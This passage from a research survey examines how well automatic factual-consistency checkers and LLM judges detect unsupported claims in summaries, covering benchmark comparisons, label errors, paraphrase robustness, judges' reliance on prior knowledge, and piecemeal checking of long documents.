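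Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that correlations across a mixed collection of summaries can mislead. If one summariser makes many errors and also writes in a style that a checker scores low, the checker's scores will seem to match people's judgments even if they don't separate that summariser's good outputs from its bad ones. They therefore used partial correlations to remove differences between summarisers and between datasets, which in effect compares each summary only with others by the same summariser on the same dataset.

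All the partial correlations were low. FactCC, the checker that Kryściński and colleagues trained on artificial errors, scored 0.20. ROUGE-1 did almost as well, at 0.14, although here it compares the output with a person's summary of the article and never uses the source. BERTScore, which does use the source, scored 0.27. FEQA, the question-answering checker that Durmus and colleagues built, scored 0.00. In their own tests it had scored 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, but those figures may have come largely from differences between summarisers.

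The next table splits the results by dataset. DAE is an entailment model that checks the grammatical links between words. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores.

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | CNN/DailyMail, rank | XSum, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
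| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

It is hard to tell how much of their agreement with people FactCC and DAE lose on XSum. The loss is about four fifths for both by ordinary correlation, but by rank correlation it is about a quarter for FactCC and nothing for DAE. The rank figures for XSum are also questionable, since a simple baseline in the same study scores 0.00 by ordinary correlation and −0.45 by rank.

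Part of it comes from the error rates. Annotators found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones, and a correlation shrinks when nearly every summary belongs to the same group. For yes-or-no labels, roughly:

r = d√(pq) / √(1 + d²pq)

If 43% of summaries have errors, a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments implies that the average scores of supported and unsupported summaries differ by about 0.78 standard deviations. With the same gap and 92% errors, the correlation would be only about 0.21. FactCC's correlation could therefore have fallen from 0.36 to 0.21 without FactCC getting any worse at telling the two groups apart.

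The datasets also differ in their most common errors, which are entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation to the many out-of-article errors. This is plausible for FactCC, because it was trained on CNN/DailyMail articles with artificial mistakes. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that such simple artificial errors don't resemble the errors that models make on XSum. But the explanation doesn't fit BERTScore, whose correlation also halved, because most of its agreement with people came from catching unverifiable statements, the category that includes out-of-article errors.

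### Newer summarisers

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine labelled datasets, including FRANK, into AggreFact. They grouped the summaries by the age of the model that wrote them and measured the checkers' balanced accuracy on each group. The table averages their results over the eight checkers with scores for every group. Four of these checkers are ChatGPT prompted in different ways.

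| Summarisers | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Early Transformer models, such as BERTSUM | 66.8% | 62.8% |
| Later models, such as BART and PEGASUS | 59.8% | 60.1% |

On summaries from older models, checkers did about 15 percentage points worse on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. On summaries from the latest group of models, they did equally well on both datasets, mainly because they got worse on CNN/DailyMail. Tang and colleagues think this is because older models made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while newer models make subtler ones. Much of the original difference between the datasets may therefore have come from easily spotted errors on CNN/DailyMail, rather than from rewording on XSum.

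One result does fit the idea that checkers rely on overlap. A checker that produces scores needs a cutoff for counting a summary as supported, and Tang and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each dataset and age group. The best cutoff was lower on average on XSum for every checker, which they attribute partly to even supported summaries scoring lower there. A developer who applies a cutoff set on copied text to reworded text would therefore probably reject many supported claims. The result doesn't establish that checkers rely on overlap, because claims that are harder to verify would also get lower scores.

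The choice of cutoff can also change which kind of error appears. Tang and colleagues compared how often checkers caught one type of error on both datasets, where the summary mentions a name or thing that isn't in the article. The simplest SummaC checker, which keeps the best entailment score for each summary sentence, caught 82% of these errors on CNN/DailyMail and 49% on XSum. A question-answering checker called QAFactEval fell from 79% to 55%. Because this comparison covers only one type of error, the mix of error types can't fully explain why checkers do worse on XSum. But the missed errors are false acceptances, and on reworded text overlap dependence should mainly cause false rejections. The lower cutoffs on XSum may have replaced false rejections with false acceptances.

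### Current standings

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, also built a larger benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. It takes only the latest group of summaries from AggreFact and adds human-labelled claims from search engines, question answering, meetings and Wikipedia. Of the 18 systems in the paper's main comparison, 16 did better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

The same is true of the current leaders. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings as of November 2026 and adds its own system, which combines three models' answers. The table shows balanced accuracy for some older and newer systems. AlignScore is a fine-tuned checker from 2023.

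| System | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| Clef | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| d1-ultra | 63.9% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| GauntletScore | 76.45% | 74.95% |

The six published systems with the highest averages score between 63.9% and 67.8% on CNN/DailyMail and between 75.5% and 78.6% on XSum. If rewording were the main difficulty, we would expect lower scores on XSum, where summaries are reworded more.

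However, these figures don't show that reworded claims are easier to check. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are longer, averaging 58 words to XSum's 25, and one wrong detail makes a whole summary unsupported. The CNN/DailyMail part also has only about 56 unsupported summaries, so each one a checker misses lowers its score by nearly a percentage point.

One way to test whether length is to blame is to split the summaries into separate facts. When *MiniCheck* did this, AlignScore rose from 52.4% to 65.6% on CNN/DailyMail and fell from 71.4% to 68.3% on XSum, so the gap between the two datasets shrank from 19 points to about 3. GPT-4's gap also shrank, from about ten points to four, but MiniCheck-FT5 got worse on both datasets. Hobbs and Hinson also split claims into parts, and their system beat two of its component models by 9 and 11 points on CNN/DailyMail. Their third component, a general frontier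 model, read each claim whole. Their averages for a smaller sample imply that it came within about two points of the full system on CNN/DailyMail. Long summaries are a problem for many checkers, but apparently less of one for the strongest models.

Low scores on CNN/DailyMail could also reflect overlap dependence, though they don't fit the prediction that checkers fail as outputs drift from their sources. A checker that relied on shared words would accept nearly all of these summaries, including the unsupported ones, and score close to 50%. AlignScore could have scored 52.4% for this reason, or because the errors are subtle and the summaries long. Separate error rates for supported and unsupported summaries in each dataset would help distinguish these explanations, but leaderboards usually publish only balanced accuracy.

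Hobbs and Hinson report false acceptance and false rejection rates across all eleven datasets now in the benchmark. Two of their component models each accepted about 33% of unsupported claims and rejected about 11% of supported ones, so false acceptance is the bigger problem overall, at least for these models.

The choice of cutoff also affects these results. The MiniCheck paper reports its main results with one standard cutoff, and further results with a separate cutoff for each dataset. With separate cutoffs, a version of SummaC with a trained final layer rose from 54.5% to 69.7% on XSum, but only from 65.2% to 67.6% on CNN/DailyMail. Its scores could separate supported from unsupported summaries on XSum, but the standard cutoff was in the wrong place.

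Small checkers have also improved a good deal. The one-billion-parameter model in *ThinknCheck* (2026) averages 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 57.5% when it is trained without that reasoning. These averages don't show whether the reasoning helps most on reworded claims.

### Summaries by large language models

The CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries in LLM-AggreFact come from models that predate ChatGPT. *FaithBench* covers summaries from ten later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and describes such models as "very abstractive". The best of the 12 checkers it tested, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 58%.

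But the team chose articles whose summaries existing checkers had disagreed about. This choice would produce low scores even if the summaries were no more reworded than others. The annotators also found the cases hard. Their agreement was sometimes no better than chance when they worked independently, and it became good only after they discussed their differences.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the same checkers on several collections in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 55.7% on FaithBench, but 79.4% on RAGTruth, whose summaries come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 79.9% on AggreFact's latest group of summaries. The AggreFact score may be inflated, because it pools the two news datasets and a checker can gain by being more lenient on CNN/DailyMail, where errors are rarer. Still, the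 RAGTruth result suggests that checkers don't fail just because a large language model wrote the summary.

Much of FaithBench's difficulty also depends on its labels. Tamber and colleagues kept only the summaries that most annotators considered clearly consistent or clearly wrong. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.5% on these, compared with 56.3% in the original test. The reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 68.8%. When it was also given people's annotations of the other nine summaries of the same article, it scored 84.0%, with a false acceptance rate of 19% and a false rejection rate of 13%. The summaries' wording did not change, so rewording can't have capped the score near 69%.

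### How reliable are the labels?

A checker can look worse because the people it is compared with are wrong or disagree. While building AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that appeared in two datasets with opposite labels. For 98 of them, the conflict was between FRANK and the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues.

Durmus and colleagues found that annotators agreed less with each other on XSum, and the same is true in two of the datasets in AggreFact. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 and 0.45 for CNN/DailyMail but 0.34 and 0.35 for XSum. We should therefore expect checkers to agree somewhat less with people on XSum, whatever the checkers rely on.

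CNN/DailyMail labels contain mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge summaries from two CNN/DailyMail collections, then asked two people to review cases where the models and the labels conflicted. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewed cases in the second collection included 34 summaries that the annotators had accepted and both models had rejected. The reviewers agreed with the models on all 34, judging that the annotators had missed errors. The reviewers had read the models' reasons first, which may have swayed them.

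With the corrected labels, the models' measured accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. That increase is as large as many of the differences between datasets that might otherwise look like an effect of rewording.

### Which comparisons control for what?

| Comparison | Controls for | Doesn't control for |
|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail against XSum | Annotation method | Error rate, error type, differences between summarisers |
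| Pagnoni and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail against XSum | Annotation method, differences between summarisers within each dataset | Error rate, error type, different summarisers on the two datasets |
| Tang and colleagues, older against newer summarisers | Dataset, error rate (through balanced accuracy) | Error type, annotators, amount of rewording |
| Tang and colleagues, one error type on both datasets | Error type | Cutoff, length, annotators |
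| LLM-AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail against XSum | Error rate, age of summarisers | Error type, length, label quality |
| FaithBench against other collections | Checker and prompt, in the tests by Tamber and colleagues | Selection of hard cases, error type, label quality |

Balanced accuracy controls for the error rate only if the labels are correct. When 90% of summaries are labelled "supported", a few mislabelled summaries among the other 10% can considerably change the measured false acceptance rate.

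These studies break down their results by dataset, summariser or type of error, but none groups the summaries within a dataset by how much wording they share with the source. Rewording claims without changing their facts would isolate the effect of wording better than such a grouping, because the more reworded summaries in a dataset would probably still contain more errors and different kinds of errors.

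## Does a checker's score move when the wording changes and the facts do not?

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, reworded summaries while trying to keep the facts the same, and measured how much each overseer's score moved. They also tested how much surface features alone can predict, and whether an LLM judge relies on prior knowledge instead of the source. They replaced some of the experiments when they revised the paper in 2025 for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, so each version has results that the other lacks.

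Ramprasad and Wallace tested six overseers. QuestEval compares answers to questions, SummaC-Conv is the version of SummaC with a trained final layer, and AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval are fine-tuned checkers. ChatGPT-DA is an LLM judge that prompts an OpenAI model to score how consistent a summary is with its source. The model was GPT-4 in 2024 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the revision.

### How much can surface features predict?

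In the first version, they trained a small neural network to predict people's labels from six numbers: the overlap in word pairs, the share of names that also occur in the source, the average similarity of each summary sentence to its closest source sentence, the share of new words, the share of new sentences, and the compression ratio. The network never receives the text, so it would have almost no way to tell the copied sentence about the bridge from the false one that swaps the divers and engineers.

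The table compares this surface classifier with the six overseers. AUC (also called AUROC) is the percent chance that a supported summary scores higher than an unsupported one, so guessing gives 50. The last two columns are rank correlations. For the first, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a network on the same surface features to predict each overseer's scores instead of people's labels.

| Overseer | AUC, documents | AUC, answers to queries | AUC, dialogues | Actual and predicted scores | Score and share of new words |
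|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 81.6 | 80.4 | 58.1 | 0.52 | −0.49 |
| SummaC-Conv | 81.3 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 0.66 | −0.58 |
| UniEval | 79.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 0.41 | −0.44 |
| AlignScore | 86.9 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 0.55 | −0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 86.4 | 90.0 | 74.2 | 0.56 | −0.54 |
| ChatGPT-DA | 85.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 0.46 | −0.47 |
| Surface classifier | 76.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 | – | – |

The surface classifier performs about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, and is clearly better than QuestEval and SummaC-Conv on dialogues. It trails the best checker by 7 to 11 points. Surface features also predict each checker's scores fairly well, and all six checkers give lower scores to summaries with more words that are not in the source.

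None of this shows that the overseers use surface features. The classifier's AUC shows that these features help predict which summaries people consider supported, presumably because reworded claims are wrong more often. An overseer that judged every summary perfectly, by meaning alone, would therefore also give lower scores on average to summaries with many new words. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge this and conclude only that existing overseers might rely on such cues.

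### Easy and hard summaries

The 2025 revision of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* uses the surface classifier in another way, to sort summaries by difficulty. For each summary, the classifier gives a probability p that the source supports it. Its prediction is "supported" if p is above 0.5, and its confidence is |p − 0.5|, the distance from an even chance. The sorting rule is:

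| Surface classifier's prediction | Confidence in the top 80% | Confidence in the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the human label | Easy | Medium |
| Contradicts the human label | Hard | Medium |

All six overseers had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did worse on the medium and hard ones. AUC already fell sharply on the medium summaries for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. It fell less there for the fine-tuned checkers and the LLM judge, but they also did poorly on the hard summaries, where UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA were the most robust.

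Given these results, the stronger overseers must be using something besides the surface classifier's features. An overseer that ranked summaries exactly as the classifier does would have an AUC of 100% on the easy summaries and 0% on the hard ones, where every supported summary has a lower p than every unsupported one.

But the drop is weak evidence that the overseers depend on overlap, because a summary counts as "hard" when the classifier's confident prediction differs from the label, and sometimes the label is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are mislabelled and that the classifier classifies 80% of summaries correctly. Its prediction will differ from the label on 190 correctly labelled summaries and 40 mislabelled ones. Mislabelled summaries then make up 17% of the cases where the prediction and the label differ, but only about 1% of the cases where they match. Ignoring the medium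 group, a perfect overseer would score 99% on easy summaries and 83% on hard ones.

Mislabelling on this scale is realistic among difficult cases. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from TRUE, a 2022 benchmark that combines 11 labelled datasets. The TRUE team examined 80 cases that the three best overseers had all misjudged and found labelling errors in 35.

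The hard group also includes supported summaries that share little wording with their sources, and people may find these harder to check too. The evidence of a shortcut would have been better if Ramprasad and Wallace had given the same three groups to human readers and found a much smaller drop for people than for overseers.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Experiments that edit a summary avoid most of these problems because they compare two versions of the same text. Earlier studies mostly inserted errors. *GO FIGURE* (2020), for example, lists five conditions that a measure of factual consistency should meet, including that its scores should fall as the number of errors rises. Ramprasad and Wallace also tested whether scores stay the same, as they should, when only the wording changes.

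They started with model-written summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported content and corrected it with as few changes as possible. They then asked GPT-4 to rewrite the uncorrected summaries in eight ways that should leave the facts alone. This gives two effects to compare:

effect of correction = score of corrected summary − score of original

effect of rewriting = score of rewritten summary − score of original

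An ideal overseer would give a summary a clearly higher score when its factual errors are corrected and nearly the same score when only its wording changes. If rewording shifts the score as much as correction does, a developer can learn little from a change in score about whether a summary has become more faithful.

The eight rewrites differ in how directly they test for overlap dependence. Going by the instructions that GPT-4 received, they should change the following:

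| Rewrite | Wording shared with the source | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Less | Very little |
| Paraphrase | Less | Sentence structure |
| Simplification | Probably less | Sentence length |
| Less varied vocabulary | More or less, depending on the words | Repetition |
| Shortening | Probably less | Length |
| Negation | Slightly less | Logical form |
| Shuffled sentences | About the same | Order of events, what pronouns refer to |
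| Added source sentence | More | Content |

Correcting the errors raised the scores of MiniCheck, AlignScore and ChatGPT-DA the most. UniEval's score rose less, and QuestEval's didn't change on average. The first version of the paper describes the rise in SummaC-Conv's score as small in one place and absent in another.

Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source without correcting the error often raised scores at least as much as correcting it did. The two versions of the paper differ on which overseers this affects. In the first, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv gained the most, and MiniCheck gained less than it did from corrections. In the revision, QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA are the only exceptions. The general finding is probably more reliable than the result for any one overseer.

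This result is also not clearly a mistake, because many overseers average over sentences or claims, and the added sentence is supported. In the three-sentence SummaC example from Laban and colleagues, adding a copied sentence that scores 0.99 would raise the average from 0.67 to 0.75. The share of supported sentences has gone up too. The higher score is a problem for anyone who reads it as a verdict on the whole summary, but it need not come from shared wording. A fairer test of overlap would add the same fact once in the source's words and once in new words, and compare the two scores.

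MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a summary was reworded with negations that preserved its meaning. In one example, the original summary said an author "mistakenly believed" that a college entrance exam, the ACT, was on a certain day, and the rewrite said the author failed to realise that the exam was not on the expected day. The LLM judge's scores also changed, but the revision describes the judge as fairly robust overall.

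A negation changes few words, so this reaction may come from a shortcut other than word overlap. Kryściński and colleagues created some of their artificial training errors by inserting a "not", and a checker trained on similar data could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of an error. The rewrite about the ACT test also has two negations and is harder for a person to follow.

Synonyms and paraphrases most directly test whether overseers fail as outputs drift from their sources, and the results are less dramatic. Ramprasad and Wallace found that paraphrasing changed the scores of only some overseers. Scores from AlignScore and MiniCheck changed under a range of harmless rewrites, while the judge's scores were mostly stable except under negation. Adding sentences with no factual content also inflated the scores of several checkers.

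### How strong is the evidence from edits?

Scoring a summary before and after rewording it avoids two problems with comparing datasets. Reworded summaries usually contain more errors than copied ones, but here the original and the rewrite should contain the same errors. Wrong human labels can't explain a change in score either, because the change is calculated without them, so it must come from something about the edit.

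The rewrites may have changed the facts, however. GPT-4 made them with instructions to keep the meaning, but it could still have dropped a detail or strengthened a claim, in which case a lower score would be correct. Ramprasad and Wallace believe such errors are rare, but they checked only some of the rewrites by hand. Even accurate rewrites may be harder to match to the source, for people as well as programs. Comparing scores before and after the edits therefore controls for error rates better than for difficulty.

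Because GPT-4 rewrote summaries that were already unsupported, the experiment also doesn't give a false rejection rate. When a paraphrase of an unsupported summary gets a lower score, the score has moved towards the right verdict, though for the wrong reason. Measuring false rejections would require rewriting the corrected summaries and counting how many of the rewrites score below the cutoff for "supported". Average changes in score can't replace this count, because with a cutoff of 0.5, a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 turns an acceptance into a rejection, but a larger fall from 0.95 to 0.80 doesn't. Large rises and falls can also cancel out in an average.

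Later studies support the general finding. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied seven such edits to summaries of long documents and again found that many checkers' scores moved, though a larger version of MiniCheck was fairly stable except on negations. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five leading checkers on 11 datasets of summaries and answers and found them biased against heavily paraphrased outputs. Reliance on surface overlap would explain this bias, but it could also arise if paraphrases are simply harder to check.

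Gharsallah and colleagues appear to disagree with Ramprasad and Wallace about which overseers are best. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with reference answers, had a language model paraphrase each answer, and then added errors in four steps. In one answer, the first step changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last step the colonies are escaping Spanish rule. An overseer's score should fall at each step, so a correlation with the error level closer to −1 is better.

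The best result, −0.87, came from RAGAS, which uses a language model to split each answer into claims and then checks them one by one. Six LLM judges that scored whole answers ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge, but did better, at −0.83, when it only split the answers into claims and a small entailment model checked them.

Gharsallah and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier paper, in which the LLM judge was the most robust overseer. They tested whether scores follow real errors, not whether scores stay the same under harmless edits, and an overseer can pass one test and fail the other. Their test also doesn't rule out that overseers rely on word overlap, because each step replaces correct words with wrong ones and so reduces the number of words the answer shares with the reference. A program that only counted shared words might have tracked the errors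 well too, but they did not include one for comparison.

### Does the judge read the source or rely on what it knows?

The LLM judge was the most robust of the six overseers to edits, but it may not always rely on the source, because a model trained on much of the internet can often tell whether a claim is true without it. In the first version of their paper, Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 score summaries with and without their sources. The two sets of scores had similar distributions, which they took as a sign that the model might be relying on its own knowledge. But the distributions could be similar even if individual summaries' scores changed, since some could have risen while others fell.

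The revision has a better test, using ConflictBank, a collection of claims from Wikipedia. Each true claim comes with a false version in which some detail has a substitute, and each false claim comes with an article altered to agree with it. Combining the two kinds of article with the two kinds of claim gives four cases:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Original article** | Supported (a) | Unsupported (c) |
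| **Altered article** | Unsupported (d) | Supported (b) |

A judge that relied only on the source would separate supported from unsupported claims as clearly with the altered articles, which contradict what the model learned in training, as with the originals. For GPT-4o-mini, the average score gap between supported and unsupported claims was significantly smaller with the altered articles. It scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered ones.

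The judge's own knowledge is the most natural explanation, because the judge, the prompt and the type of claim stay the same. Overlap is unlikely to be the cause, since a true claim and its false version differ only in the substituted detail. But an altered article might still contain traces of the original fact, which would make the "unsupported" true claim partly supported.

The rate at which GPT-4o-mini preferred the true claim outright when the article contradicted it rose about fifteenfold but remained low, at 3.1%. That figure excludes ties and narrow wins for the supported claim. The shrinking gap between the two claims' scores could matter more in practice, because an overseer usually judges one claim at a time against a fixed cutoff. It may wrongly accept a true but unsupported claim that scores too high, or wrongly reject a supported but false claim that scores too low.

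Later results range from almost no effect to a very large one. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares sentences that models wrote from factual, fictional and counterfactual inputs. On a 1-to-5 faithfulness scale, the main judge, a Kimi model, scored sentences from counterfactual inputs only 0.049 points lower than sentences from factual ones, and a DeepSeek judge scored them 0.177 points lower. Neither judge penalised sentences it believed to be counterfactual more than human annotators did.

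Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects in question answering. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. Then they swapped the reference for a wrong answer. If the right answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible swap was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, while a random swap could be anyone from the dataset. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time. The table shows some of their results on SciQ, a set of science questions.

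| Judge | Random swap, before | Random swap, after | Plausible swap, before | Plausible swap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The judges' most common mistake was to reject candidates that matched the swapped reference. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to 36.2%, which is possible only if it also accepted at least 28% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

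Lee and colleagues also tested swaps that agreed with the judge's mistaken belief. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, which is good evidence that conflict with the judge's knowledge caused the drop. Random swaps lowered accuracy more than plausible ones, perhaps because a random name is often an absurd answer to the question. An altered Wikipedia article, by contrast, gives the judge a whole text that agrees with the false claim, which may be one reason GPT-4o-mini did so much better on ConflictBank.

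This weakness is much smaller in some newer models. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of Lee and colleagues' four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B did far better than the ordinary one. Asking GPT-4o to reason first had mixed effects. On SciQ, the drop caused by plausible swaps shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but the drop caused by random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the random-swap drop to 34.1 points.

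## What happens when a claim condenses or reasons from many parts of a source?

Most of the sources discussed so far were short enough for a checker to compare each claim with the whole text. A court judgment or a novel is too long for many checkers, so they receive it in pieces. Claims about long sources also tend to condense more, and one sentence of a book summary may rest on events in several chapters. An overseer may wrongly reject such a claim because the wording is new, because evidence is missing, or because it failed to make a step of reasoning.

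### Checking a long source piece by piece

The usual procedure for long sources has four steps:

1. A language model turns each claim and each source sentence into an embedding, a vector meant to represent its meaning.
2. For each claim, a program retrieves the K source sentences whose embeddings are most similar to the claim's.
3. The program adds the w sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence to make a snippet, and a checker scores the claim against each snippet.
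4. The claim keeps its highest score, and the output's score is the average over its claims.

For an output with m claims:

score of claim = highest checker score over its K snippets

score of output = (1 / m) × Σ over claims of the score of each claim

An early chapter in a long history of Ostley Bridge might say that the bridge opened in May 1931, and a much later one that engineers closed it in June 1968 because divers found cracks in two piers. Suppose a summary includes the claim "The crossing was 37 years old when damage shut it." The book supports this claim, but no single snippet does. An ideal checker, which gives 1 to supported claims and 0 to all others, would correctly give 0 for each snippet, so the claim would score 0. If the summary made two other claims, each supported by a single sentence, the summary would score 0.67 instead of 1. The procedure would falsely reject the claim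 even though the checker doesn't rely on surface overlap.

When a claim combines facts from two sentences in a source, a wider snippet helps only if those sentences are close together. A snippet that includes one of the sentences and the w sentences on either side of it will contain the other only if the two are at most w sentences apart.

Splitting the claim into smaller ones doesn't always help either. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 to help it expand into healthcare. One text mentions an acquisition in 2020, a second mentions another, and a third describes the company's strategy that year. A program can separate the acquisitions from the strategy, but checking that there were two acquisitions still requires both of the first two texts.

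Their system instead gathers relevant sentences from all the texts and has a language model judge them together. If the model rejects the claim, the system searches again, including behind texts where it had found nothing, because missed evidence leads to false rejections. The system beat the methods they compared it with on two collections, one with 734 claims about 22 books.

Surface similarity can affect the piecemeal procedure at two points. A reworded claim may fail to retrieve the right sentences, and even when it retrieves them, the checker may give it a low score. For example, if retrieval succeeds for 80% of supported claims, and the checker accepts 80% of those and none of the rest, the procedure accepts 64% of supported claims. If rewording lowers both rates to 70%, it accepts 49%.

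By contrast, an unsupported claim that borrows the source's words, such as the false sentence about the divers and the engineers, would probably lead the checker to retrieve the sentence it distorts, which the checker needs to catch the error. Such a claim is more likely to be wrongly accepted if the checker keeps only the highest score across snippets. If a checker had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a claim on each of five snippets, and these errors were independent, it would have a 23% chance of accepting the claim overall.

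### Do embeddings follow meaning or wording?

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested embeddings with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else.

| Original | What the paraphrase changes | What the distractor changes |
|---|---|---|
| "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." | Starts with the building and puts the motorcycle in it | Moves the motorcycle outside |
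| "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." | Mentions the cupcake before the spoon | Swaps the spoon and the cupcake |
| "Justin Fleming was originally from" | Uses "native to" for "originally from" | Names a different person |

A model passes if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

distance(original, paraphrase) < min(distance(original, distractor), distance(paraphrase, distractor))

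Placing the texts at random would pass a third of the time. Two dedicated embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a version of Gemma 3, were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as "inside" becoming "outside". General language models also often failed on these subtler changes, even in their last layers.

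These failures may harm retrieval less than they first seem. If a claim says the motorcycle is inside and the source says it is outside, the checker needs that source sentence. Retrieval would suffer more if a sentence about something else crowded out the right one because it shared more words with the claim. The distractors with different names come closer to this case, and the embedding models handled them well. But many systems use older embedding models. For instance, the long-document study by Mujahid and colleagues retrieved sentences with a small BERT-based encoder that the test did not include.

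When a similarity score is used directly as the verdict, ranking a distractor above the real summary is an error. Rizwan and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and had a language model write a distractor for each, a text that reused the article's distinctive words but was about a different subject. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of the articles. BARTScore, which measures how likely a summarisation model would be to write a text given the article, did so for 20%. Real XSum summaries often contain unsupported details, so some deserve a low score, but a text about a different subject should still score lower.

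### Stories, judgments and research papers

Mujahid and colleagues applied the piecemeal procedure to three collections: summaries of science fiction stories, summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and answers to scientific questions that draw on several computer science papers. Average source length ranged from about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the stories to nearly 15,000 for the papers. They tested six overseers, and the table shows three. MiniCheck's whole-document scores come from another part of the study, where it apparently received the full source instead of snippets.

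| Overseer | Evidence it received | Stories | Judgments | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Retrieved sentences only | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | Two neighbours on each side | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| AlignScore | Retrieved sentences only | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| AlignScore | Two neighbours on each side | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | Retrieved sentences only | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
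| MiniCheck | Two neighbours on each side | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| MiniCheck | Whole document | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

Adding neighbouring sentences to the snippet raised AlignScore's average on the judgments from 0.36 to 0.64 but barely changed SummaC-Conv's. SummaC-Conv compares the claim with one sentence at a time, so a wider snippet gives it more sentences to choose from but doesn't let it combine them.

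The claims and documents are the same in every row, so differences in wording can't explain why MiniCheck's average on the stories rose from 0.11 to 0.56. Much of the original shortfall must have come from missing context. That context could be a distant fact or just the name that "he" or "it" refers to, without which a sentence on its own can be useless.

Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these summaries, so the higher scores may not be more accurate. Because people wrote the summaries, most of the claims are probably supported, and a score of 0.11 looks far too low. But a longer text also contains more material that could make a false claim look supported, so a checker that became more lenient with length would produce the same rise.

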